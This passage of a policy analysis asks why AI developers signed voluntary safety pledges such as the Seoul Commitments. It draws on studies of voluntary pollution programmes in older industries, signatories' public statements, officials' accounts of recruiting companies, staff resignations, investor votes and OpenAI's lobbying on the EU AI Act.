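| **Low compliance cost** | Nearly every company invited (A) | Vague, unless companies already do what it demands (B) | No change (D) | Early weakening, or none if the text is vague enough to ignore (E) | No change (F) |
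| **Industry baseline** | Close competitors, if their main rivals also sign | Precise (C) | No direct change (D) | No change if rivals pay too, otherwise weakening | Weakening (G) |
| **Staff and investors** | Companies that depend on scarce researchers or nervous investors | Precise about internal duties | No change (D) | Weakening, with protests from staff (E) | Weakening (G) |
| **Sincere concern** | Worried companies, though others can copy them | Precise and hard to revise (C) | No change (D) | Late weakening (E) | Weakening if leaders fear the rival's dominance (G), otherwise no change (F) |

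## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in older industries

Only twenty companies have signed the Seoul Commitments, too few to show statistically whether firms that sign for different reasons later behave differently. Older industries offer larger samples. In the 1990s, hundreds of US companies, including chemical makers and electric utilities, joined voluntary environmental programmes while federal agencies collected emissions data on both members and non-members. Researchers could therefore study which firms joined and whether they then polluted less.

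The main difficulty in these studies is that firms choose whether to join a programme. If firms that are already cutting pollution join more readily, the programme will appear to work even if it changes nothing. A useful programme may appear to fail if heavy polluters join to improve their image. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they deal with this self-selection.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

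In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes across US trade associations, notes that they emerged in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. Basta, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, mentions another view, that the industry needed to head off "an avalanche of regulation". The industry may therefore have wanted to repair its reputation, forestall regulation, or both.

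Like the Seoul Commitments, the codes required firms to have certain procedures but let each firm set its own targets. A firm could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress every year, no outsider had to check these assessments, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

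King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which US plants above a certain size must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They estimated each plant's normal emissions for each year from its size and product type, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

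Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, tended to be larger than other firms, more concentrated in chemicals, and better known to the business students whom King and Lenox surveyed. Such firms have the most to lose when the industry's reputation suffers. Members also polluted more than other firms of similar size making similar products.

After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year on the relative measure. Non-members' annual rate of improvement also rose more after the programme began, by about 11 percentage points compared with about two for members. King and Lenox suggest that activists and regulators may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme.

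The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement, rather than that it made firms worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that test has little power because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to large cuts that it would probably have made anyway.

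Economists call it *adverse selection* when a programme attracts the firms that least deserve the credit it gives. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses it as one of three threats to self-regulation, alongside free riding and moral hazard, which here means joining and then making no effort. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade-association programmes. Their results suggest that heavier polluters tend to join when a programme has no sanctions, and that a credible threat of expulsion discourages them. However, the programmes were in different industries, so differences other than sanctions might explain who joined.

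The evidence from Responsible Care on which firms join is also limited because the industry's main trade association required members to accept the code. A firm may have accepted it to keep its membership and the lobbying that came with it. Signing the Seoul Commitments brought no such benefits, so a company's decision to sign was more clearly about the pledge itself.

### The dispute over 33/50

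In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It invited more than 8,000 firms to join this 33/50 Program, and nearly 1,200 did, according to Resources for the Future's *A voluntary approach to environmental regulation*. Firms could withdraw without penalty. The EPA also declared participation "enforcement neutral". Innes and Sam quote its promise that firms would get no relief from normal enforcement if they joined and no special scrutiny if they did not.

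Some polluters had already responded to reputational pressure before the programme existed. According to Resources for the Future, citizen groups took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times naming the worst corporate polluters, and firms that featured prominently immediately approached the EPA and pledged to do better.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies had strong incentives to join because they could gain public recognition and might avoid future liabilities and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. After correcting for self-selection, they concluded that participation reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered firms' current return on investment while raising their expected long-run profitability. If that is right, members accepted lower returns now for an expected later benefit, which fits the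 motives of building a reputation or pre-empting regulation better than the idea that firms signed because the pledge cost them nothing.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion about emissions, attributing the fall in releases to a trend that would have continued without the programme. (This is Neha Khanna, not Madhu Khanna of Khanna and Damon.) The 1988 baseline makes this a serious possibility, because any cut a firm made in the three years before the launch counted towards its target.

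Later studies looked at individual plants, since a firm could join while only some of its plants took part. *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program* covers 1991 to 1995 and finds that the more polluting plants within a firm were more likely to participate, but finds no such pattern across firms. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participants were 38 per cent more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution-prevention practices, and that those that adopted them cut their releases substantially. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, describe the earlier firm-level evidence as mixed, which seems fair. The evidence that some members changed their practices is stronger than the evidence that the programme as a whole reduced pollution.

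Comparing members with non-members can also hide the effects of pre-emption. If firms cut pollution because they fear a law that would apply to everyone, firms outside the programme have the same reason to cut, so the two groups may improve equally. The study would then find that the programme had no effect, even though the threat of a law had a large one.

### Early and late joiners among electric utilities

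The most useful study for this question is *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009), which examined which electric utilities joined the Climate Challenge programme and what they did. The industry openly created the programme to avoid regulation. In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would return its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and his administration was considering tradable emission credits. Electric utilities were among the largest emitters. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped set up the programme with the Department of Energy, and the department wrote on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

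Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported on it every year. The department reviewed the reports but imposed no penalty for failure, and utilities could leave at any time. By the end, participants had signed 124 agreements, some covering several firms. Some utilities helped negotiate the rules and signed at a ceremony in March 1995, which Vice President Al Gore attended. Others signed between late 1995 and 1998.

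The sample contains 132 large investor-owned utilities, of which 62 joined early, 21 joined late and 49 never joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to fall into each group, given its circumstances. They then tested whether these probabilities predicted each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, after allowing for its use of fossil fuel, the age of its generators and other differences. They called participation "substantive" if participants performed better environmentally than non-participants, and "symbolic" if they did not.

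Early joiners faced more political pressure. The study measures this pressure partly by how often a state's members of Congress voted for environmental legislation, on a scale from 0 to 100. It estimates that a score 20 points higher raised a utility's odds of joining early, rather than staying out, by about a third. Membership of the trade association more than doubled those odds, and being one of the four largest electricity sellers in a state nearly tripled them. Early joiners had also spent more on air-pollution equipment and on regulatory proceedings.

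Unlike early joiners, late joiners could not be distinguished from utilities that never joined on political pressure, association membership or visibility. They had spent less on pollution equipment than either of the other groups. Staying out may have become more embarrassing by the time they signed. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had failed to join. A utility could remove that ground for criticism by signing late. By October 1996 the department was also announcing that participants had promised almost half of the emission cuts the country had committed to, so a newcomer could expect the programme to look successful without its help.

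Participants as a group did not reduce their emissions significantly more than non-participants, but early joiners did. Late joiners showed no significant reduction. For a utility that began at the national average of 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the model predicts 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early. The paper reports this as a 14.1 per cent decrease, which appears to be the total fall of 70 per cent divided by five years.

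The estimate that joining early cut emissions by 70 per cent is hard to believe. The average generating unit in the sample dated from the late 1950s, and few utilities could have replaced enough of their plants in four years to achieve that. The figure compares a utility that was certain to join early with one that was certain to stay out, and few real utilities were certain to do either. The model also estimates the level of emissions in each year without controlling for the level before the programme began. Early joiners may have been cleaner from the start, which would inflate the estimate, although the analysis does control for their spending on pollution equipment.

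A second problem bears on motives. The method assumes that political pressure affects emissions only by making a utility more likely to join. But a utility in a state with environmentally minded politicians might have cut its emissions even without a programme, in which case the pressure would have caused both the cuts and the early signing.

The result for late joiners is also less certain than the label "symbolic" implies. There were only 21 of them, so the margin of error includes both no reduction and a reduction about half as large as the early joiners'.

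Even with these reservations, the study suggests that the utilities with the strongest reason to pre-empt regulation did the most, and that those that joined once the programme was well known did the least. This pattern fits the theory of pre-emption and is some evidence against the usual suspicion of companies that sign to avoid a law. But early joiners also had other reasons to act. The department had suggested that recorded cuts might earn credit under a future trading system, and utilities that had already invested could hope to impose similar costs on competitors.

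The early joiners' tolerance of companies that contributed little is harder to explain. Delmas and Montes-Sancho draw one explanation from Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), which is that committed members may prefer a full membership list to a shorter one limited to companies that keep their commitments. A prominent utility that left in protest would have drawn attention to the programme's failings and perhaps brought about the regulation it feared.

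### Which motives went with real change

Other evidence supports the view that firms do more when a regulator or legislature might act. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this prediction of their pre-emption model with state-level data on toxic releases in the US. They treated membership of conservation groups as a sign of how easily consumers could organise to demand a law, and found that releases fell faster in states where membership was higher. But members of these groups could also embarrass or boycott a firm, so the result may partly reflect concern for reputation. Delmas and Montes-Sancho used a similar measure, membership of the Sierra Club, and found that it did not predict which utilities joined Climate Challenge. They suggest that the utilities cared more about pre-empting regulation than about pleasing environmental groups.

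Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. A regulator who extracts a promise by threatening a company may therefore get a less sincere one. However, these facilities were promising to comply with existing law, while AI developers mostly promise things that no law required when they signed.

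*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), a study of a programme in Ohio, also suggests that regulatory attention matters. Participants reduced the emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants did. Case studies from Europe and the United States in Delmas and Terlaak's *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2002) suggest that firms and regulators carry out negotiated agreements when regulators can credibly commit to the agreed objectives, and that such commitment is harder where power is fragmented and many groups can influence policy. A firm has less reason to accept voluntary limits if another part of the government can legislate anyway.

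Reputation has a weaker record. It seems to bring firms into programmes, as with the polluters in the newspaper advertisement and the large, well-known chemical companies, but it does less to make them perform well after they join. The difference may depend on whether anyone checks their performance. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies and found that non-participants outperformed participants in self-monitored programmes by 24 per cent, according to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). Darnall blamed weak goals as well as the lack of outside oversight. Some members met a programme's requirements while firms outside it had set themselves harder ones.

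An industry baseline can work, but the best example had favourable conditions. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US operators policed each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which one detailed history credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation limited competition between them. There was also a federal regulator, to which INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King's later summary in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly says that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

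Bad publicity about a code can lead an industry to strengthen it. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the chemical association responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. This gives some hope that weak pledges can be strengthened, although these changes came more than a decade after the programme started.

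None of these studies measures whether executives cared about pollution or whether staff pressed them to act. Early joiners' past spending on pollution equipment could reflect concern, but it could equally reflect old regulations or cheap opportunities to save fuel. The studies therefore provide the most evidence on pre-emption and reputation, and almost none on two of the six explanations, executives' concern and staff pressure.

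### How far the findings apply to AI

The small number of AI developers is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose that six of twelve developers faced a serious threat of regulation and the other six faced none. Suppose also that five of the first group kept a pledge but only two of the second did. Even if the threat made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 12 per cent of the time. With 120 developers and the same proportions, the probability would be less than one in a million.

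Researchers studying the AI pledges would also struggle to correct for self-selection. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study of Responsible Care, covers 2,735 plants and uses the characteristics of a firm's other plants to account for why it joined. A frontier AI developer has no equivalent set of separate sites, each with its own record. Researchers would lack a good comparison group too. About seven in eight of the firms that the EPA invited to join 33/50 stayed out, whereas most of the leading Western AI developers signed the Seoul Commitments. The developers that did not sign differ from the signatories in nationality, size or business, any of which might explain a difference in behaviour.

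Outcomes are even harder to measure. Pollution researchers had figures in pounds that companies were required to report, but they still had trouble deciding which chemicals mattered most. King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with a set that the EPA was developing and found a correlation of only 0.43. No one has comparable figures for how much danger an AI model creates. The Seoul text focuses mainly on severe, rare harms, so a year without one reveals little about a company's safeguards. Researchers can count published frameworks and tests, but these are inputs, like the Responsible Care codes, and a company could score well on them and still release a more dangerous model.

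Much of the evidence on AI companies also comes from the companies themselves. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) relied on mandatory reports of toxic emissions because Kim and Lyon had found that firms' voluntary reports to the US government about greenhouse gas cuts were strategically biased. An outsider who scores an AI developer from its own policy documents has no mandatory record of the same quality to check those documents against.

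AI models change too fast for the methods that worked on power stations. A utility produced the same electricity in 2000 as in 1995, often from the same generators, so researchers could compare its emissions per megawatt-hour across those years. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year. It could double its testing while its models become dangerous faster than its tests improve. Researchers would need a norm for how risky a model of a given capability is, like the one King and Lenox had for the emissions of a plant of a given size, but none exists.

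Because of these obstacles, the figures from older industries can't be applied directly to AI, but those cases still give reasons to expect some outcomes more than others. The Seoul Commitments share the features that accompanied weak results in Responsible Care: self-chosen targets, no required outside check and no penalties. Having few leading developers is an advantage, since it makes the group more like the nuclear operators than the chemical industry. But the nuclear operators hardly competed with each other, and a regulator could close their plants.

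The finding about early and late joiners needs particular care because the early utilities had negotiated for more than a year and faced more political pressure than the rest. The four companies that joined the Seoul Commitments late differ from the original signatories in too many other ways for a fair comparison. The first and later signatories of the White House commitments are a closer parallel, and Wang and colleagues' scores allow a rough comparison between them.

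The older studies also provide little evidence about what firms do when the threat of regulation falls, because they mostly compare firms under more pressure with firms under less. Delmas and Montes-Sancho note that they did not examine whether outside political changes reduced the threat of regulation during the programme. A utility that did more because its politicians were hostile may have cut back once those politicians lost interest, or it may have kept equipment it had already paid for, such as scrubbers. AI developers can reverse their safety measures more easily, for example by dropping a test or rewriting a threshold before the next release.

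## What signatories, officials, staff and investors said and did around the signing

Researchers studying older industries had data on pollution but couldn't measure what executives believed or what their employees demanded. There is more evidence of both for the AI pledges. Companies gave reasons when they signed, officials have described how they recruited the companies, and employees have resigned publicly or testified to legislators.

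Statements made for a government press release reveal little about motive. Remarks that are awkward for the speaker, or that were made before there was a pledge to defend, are better evidence.

### What the companies said on the day

The UK government's announcement of 21 May 2024 quotes people from thirteen of the sixteen original signatories, all except Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung Electronics. The quotations from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI came from executives in charge of legal or public affairs. A government's request for a quotation would reach those executives whatever the company's motive for signing, so their role doesn't show that the companies saw the pledge as a way of managing governments, though they may have.

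Several speakers hoped that other developers would adopt the same practices, which is consistent with wanting an industry baseline. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind expected the commitments to establish "best practices on frontier AI safety among leading developers". David Zapolsky of Amazon called the commitments the culmination of a multi-year effort to set global norms, and Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI praised the two governments for getting developers everywhere to implement the state of the art. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed "broader implementation" of practices such as OpenAI's existing safety framework. But a company that already had such practices might say the same just to get credit for them.

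Microsoft and Anthropic mostly described their own records. Brad Smith said Microsoft's work on responsible AI began in 2016, and Michael Sellitto said Anthropic, "as a safety-focused organization", had prioritized policies, red-teaming and outside experts. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the summit, so all three had already produced the main document the pledge required. This supports the explanation that companies signed because the pledge required little new work, though a sincerely worried company would also have written a framework without waiting for a summit.

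Makanju added that OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, which is close to the part of the text that lets companies revise their promises. Her praise for this flexibility is telling because few of the speakers praised any specific feature of the drafting.

Some statements had little to do with the pledge. Nick Clegg of Meta promoted Llama 3, the company's latest model, without mentioning the pledge. He also looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives", which suggests Meta wanted fewer overlapping demands. Aidan Gomez of Cohere was pleased that governments and industry were paying more attention to misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight. The Seoul text is mainly about severe risks, so Cohere seems to have signed a document whose priorities it only partly shared. Signing would still have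 been easy if the pledge required little of Cohere and pleased two governments.

Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Zhipu.ai, also did not mention the pledge, but he spoke more earnestly than most about the "crucial responsibility" that comes with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories, including Zhipu, had published a safety framework months after the deadline.

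Two speakers welcomed regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM favoured "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the pledge would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. A company hoping to pre-empt a law would have little reason to say this, but neither remark commits a company to much, since Hendrycks was an adviser who ran a separate safety non-profit and IBM could still call any particular bill ineffective.

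None of the thirteen company statements mentioned the pause pledge, but people outside the companies noticed it at once. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was excited that so many parties had agreed to set red lines. A company that signed mainly to look careful, or that wanted to make the promise hard to escape, had good reason to publicize its most impressive commitment. The omission fits better with companies that expected the pledge never to apply to them, but the statements are only a few sentences long, so this is only a hint.

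Companies may also have had little to gain from discussing the details. An observer complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people mostly noticed which companies had a safety framework and paid almost no attention to what the frameworks said or whether companies followed them. If customers and journalists were no more attentive, a company could get most of the reputational benefit by signing and publishing something.

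### How officials recruited the companies

Officials have said more about Bletchley than about Seoul. The fullest account comes from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit and, according to TIME, led its negotiations. Six days after the summit, he told MPs that the government had invited nine developers to agree to testing before release, and that all nine had accepted (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Seven of the nine had signed the White House commitments in July 2023. The two that the government added were Mistral AI, which had raised a lot of money and released its models openly, and a company run by Elon Musk.

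The government had therefore mostly invited companies that had already agreed to similar measures. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had discussed voluntary safety measures with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. In June the three companies agreed to give the government's new AI taskforce access to their models. They signed the White House commitments in July and accepted the testing agreement in November. By the time of the Seoul summit, refusing to sign would have been harder to explain than signing. These companies' reasons for making the first promise in 2023 probably matter more than their thinking in May 2024.

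Clifford said companies needed a joint agreement because they were competing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which in his view had worked only because no other significant company was then selling a comparable chatbot. With rivals in the market, every extra month of testing would be a month in which consumers could not use the product. He told MPs that the agreement created a "common baseline". This is the industry-baseline explanation almost word for word. Clifford had just negotiated with the companies, but he gave this as his own argument for the agreement and did not attribute it to them.

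He also conceded that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". That should have worried any company that signed because it feared careless rivals.

Clifford said officials wanted to test models in the form the public would use, and had not asked for the model weights. Even this limited access required contracts that he described as "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets and security risks involved. Agreeing in principle to give testers access was evidently easier for the companies than providing it.

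Some companies may have signed for reasons unconnected with AI. In *Matt Clifford*, a ChinaTalk interview, Clifford recalled approaching the talks with a narrow question about AI, "What can we trade here?", but finding that he had to consider the UK's whole relationship with the big technology companies. The Online Safety Bill, which some of them disliked, was in progress at the time. Clifford did not claim that anyone exchanged a signature for a concession. But Meta and Google, which run large social platforms, could have seen an AI pledge as an easy way to please a government they disagreed with on another issue. This would make less sense for Anthropic or OpenAI, which had no such platforms.

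The companies were probably not trying to prevent a British AI law in 2023, because the government was not proposing one. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, told MPs that a bill was unnecessary while there was no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a July 2022 policy paper that already favoured guidance and voluntary measures over new regulatory burdens. If the companies wanted to pre-empt a law, it was probably an EU, US federal or US state law.

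The British case looks more like the alternative Lyon described, in which a government uses a voluntary scheme because it cannot pass anything stronger, except that the British government didn't want to pass anything stronger. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected something similar of the White House. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, she said that a split Congress might have left officials unable to do much directly, and that they wanted to "look like they're doing something".

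Very little is public about how the wording was agreed. Clifford declined to tell MPs what individual participants had said in negotiations. Bender thought the vagueness of the White House text could reflect what the companies were willing to accept. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, thought the companies wanted to help write the standards by which others would judge them. Both were outsiders commenting on the White House text. The many qualifiers in the Seoul text are consistent with their suspicions, but also with the simpler explanation that sixteen companies had to agree on it.

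The recruiters had less success in China. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese companies before Seoul, but only Zhipu signed at the summit. He doubts that the others simply lacked interest. In 2023, Clifford had likewise found Chinese companies and officials more willing to discuss AI risks than he expected, and they listed much the same dangers as Western researchers. But he told MPs that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, so most of them had less to lose by declining an invitation from London and Seoul.

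Officials want the summits to look successful, and some also have ties to the companies. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, a job covered in *Advice Letter: Rishi Sunak, Senior Advisor, Anthropic PBC*, from the committee that vets former ministers' appointments. This need not have affected anything he said in 2024. Still, it makes sense to give more weight to what officials admitted against their own interest, such as Clifford's remark about reneging, than to Clifford's assurance that the companies were acting in good faith.

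### Warnings from before the pledges

The best evidence of sincere concern comes from before the companies had any pledge to justify. On 30 May 2023, about seven weeks before the White House commitments, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks runs, organised the statement. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed.

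Altman had testified before a Senate subcommittee two weeks before the extinction warning, and the three chief executives had just met Sunak. They already knew that governments were deciding what to do about their companies, and the warning could have helped them appear responsible.

Critics also argue that talk of danger advertises the product, because a model that could threaten humanity must be very powerful, and that power appeals to investors and customers. Bender made a related objection to the White House commitments, which refer to models that might copy themselves. She saw this as part of an "AI hype train" that treats language models as a step towards AGI. She added that Nvidia and IBM engaged in this hype less, which might help explain why they had not signed.

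Nvidia and IBM signed less than two months later, so her explanation no longer fit the list of signatories. The general objection still applies, because a company can exaggerate its product's power whether or not it signs anything.

Older statements are a better test of sincerity, since the speakers had less to sell. In 2011, when DeepMind was a new start-up without a product, its co-founder Shane Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Such warnings might still have attracted researchers and donors, but both men gave them years before they had chatbots to sell, so the simplest reading is that they meant what they said.

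These early statements make it more believable that there was sincere concern at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they don't show how much it contributed to the companies' decisions to sign. Fear did not stop either man from building the technology, and a founder's old views may have little influence on a company that has since hired thousands of employees or taken billions of dollars from a corporate partner.

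Companies did not have to be concerned about extinction to sign. No leader of Meta signed the 2023 statement, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed such fears. Meta still signed the White House commitments, accepted the Bletchley testing agreement and signed again in Seoul, so at least one major signatory must have had a different reason.

### Resignations and open letters

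In May 2024 OpenAI lost the two leaders of its "superalignment" team, its main research team on long-term safety, which worked on how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, announced on 14 May that he was leaving, and Jan Leike resigned at almost the same time. On 17 May Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI was on the list of Seoul signatories on 21 May.

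The resignations came too late to explain much about why OpenAI signed, because two governments and sixteen companies had to settle the text before the ceremony. OpenAI had also signed the White House commitments ten months earlier and published its own framework in December 2023. At most, the bad publicity made it harder for the company to withdraw at the last minute.

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike left after struggling for computing power despite that promise, and within two weeks he had joined Anthropic. He was not asking for a new pledge and was unlikely to find one reassuring, so any pressure his departure put on OpenAI was to keep the promises it had already made.

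Staff had shown their power before then, but they had not used it to demand caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed the threat. Altman returned within days. Other companies could learn that employees can force a decision, and that most may side with management against the people whose job is to restrain it.

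On 4 June 2024, two weeks after Seoul, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI (eleven) and Google DeepMind (two) published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously. They doubted that all AI companies would voluntarily share information about risks. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels fail.

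The Seoul Commitments offer them none of this. If the companies had signed mainly to calm worried staff, they would presumably have offered something those staff wanted. The omission is fairly strong evidence against staff pressure as the main explanation, although the letter came from a small group, mostly at one company.

Several former insiders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that safety staff were losing influence (Miller 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). William Saunders, who had signed the open letter, said he resigned from OpenAI after it cut back his team and he "lost faith" in its decisions about AGI. David Evan Harris said his former teams at Meta, which worked on election interference and responsible AI, no longer existed. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Microsoft and Google, said promotions and pay rises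 push employees to release products. All three had left these companies and were arguing for legislation, so they were likely to stress the failures. Still, their accounts make it hard to believe that safety staff could dictate what their companies signed.

The influence may have run the other way, from the summits to safety staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the summits with having "empowered internal safety teams at AI companies", though the memo gives no examples. Henry de Zoete, one of its main contributors, was the UK's co-lead negotiator for Seoul, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Henry de Zoete*, so he was in a position to know but also had a reason to think well of the summits. The claim is plausible, because a researcher who wants another month of testing has a better argument if her company has promised two governments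 that it will test. Safety staff might then have favoured signing because they had little power in their companies and hoped to use the pledge later.

By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees from nearly a dozen AI firms had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and two companies had endorsed it. The letter came more than two years after the Seoul summit, so it cannot explain why anyone signed there, but it matters more for whether companies keep their pledges. Employees acting together at several competing companies are harder to ignore than thirteen people mostly from one company, because a manager can't assume that rivals will escape the same demands. It is unclear whether the two companies endorsed the letter to placate their employees or because their leaders already agreed with it.

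### What investors asked for

Shareholders of the listed signatories held public votes on AI safety, but investors in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral AI did not, because those companies were private in 2024. In December 2023 Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. In 2024 shareholders voted on similar proposals at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, and on a proposal for a board committee on AI at Amazon. Support ranged from about a tenth of the votes at Amazon to about a fifth at Microsoft.

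Only the Microsoft vote took place before the Seoul announcement, and Microsoft had already signed the White House commitments. The other companies knew the votes were coming, since shareholders file proposals months before a meeting, but they had little to fear from them. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes, so no proposal can pass against their wishes. The pledges also covered different risks from the proposals, so an investor worried about misinformation would gain nothing from a promise about biological weapons or models that escape human control.

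Private investors had more influence, and the witnesses before the Senate expected them to use it against the pledges. The witnesses warned that companies were under pressure to earn revenue from AI quickly enough to justify the investment. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman, said the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Miller notes that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion a few weeks after the hearing, which lifted its valuation from $86 billion to $157 billion. Investors who had bought in at that price had little reason to want a pledge to pause that could delay a product.

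## What the companies asked of lawmakers before and after signing

If a company signed a safety pledge to hold off a law, it would likely cite the pledge when a legislature considers one. In lobbying letters, OpenAI and several trade groups argued that voluntary pledges made a state law less necessary. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of pledge, and by 2026 OpenAI was also asking for binding rules, provided they were national.

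### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

OpenAI lobbied lawmakers before it signed any pledge. In 2022 the European Union was drafting its AI Act, a general law that puts strict duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials that June, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which TIME later published with an article by Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI mainly asked that the law not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high risk by default. Microsoft and Google had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that applied a model to a risky task rather than on those that built it.

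In the white paper, OpenAI described its precautions at length, including a ban on generating images of specific people, and called its approach "industry-leading". It then warned that the draft might cover all its general-purpose systems. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, took the message to be "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI did not write that outright, and an official who knew about the June meeting told TIME that its staff had not explicitly asked for lighter rules in return for their precautions. Still, the company was already presenting voluntary measures to lawmakers who were deciding how strictly to regulate it.

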